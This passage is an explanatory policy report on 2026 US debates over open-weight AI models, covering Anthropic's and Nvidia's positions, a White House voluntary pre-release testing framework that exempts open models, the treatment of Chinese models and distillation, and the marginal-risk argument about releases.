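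Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models as a category, but wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He worries that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a virus could spread long before anyone can produce and distribute a vaccine. Nvidia, a signatory, answers that misuse isn't unique to open models and that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Axios notes that a company's business helps to predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commercial interest doesn't make either argument wrong, and it doesn't fully explain the companies' positions, since Google and OpenAI also signed despite selling mostly closed models.

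In early August, the White House told companies about a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. It left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that under the unpublished text, nothing in the framework may be read as restricting open models after release. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article, defends the exemption by arguing that closed and open models have different life cycles and security properties. The difference is real, but it is also a reason to test open models more carefully before release, because nobody can recall their weights. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials said they were considering extending the framework to open models.

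The government has treated Chinese models as a separate problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he supported open-source AI but that the government could sanction companies that copied American models by covert distillation, according to TechRadar. He also mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, as reported in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. By mid-October, the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

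Restricting American releases alone would have a limited effect on misuse while comparable Chinese weights remain available, because an attacker could adapt those instead. Each developer can then argue that its own release adds little marginal risk. That may be true of each release separately, even if together they make harmful adaptation much easier. Only an agreement covering the main developers in both countries could change what an attacker can download, and even that would apply only to future models.
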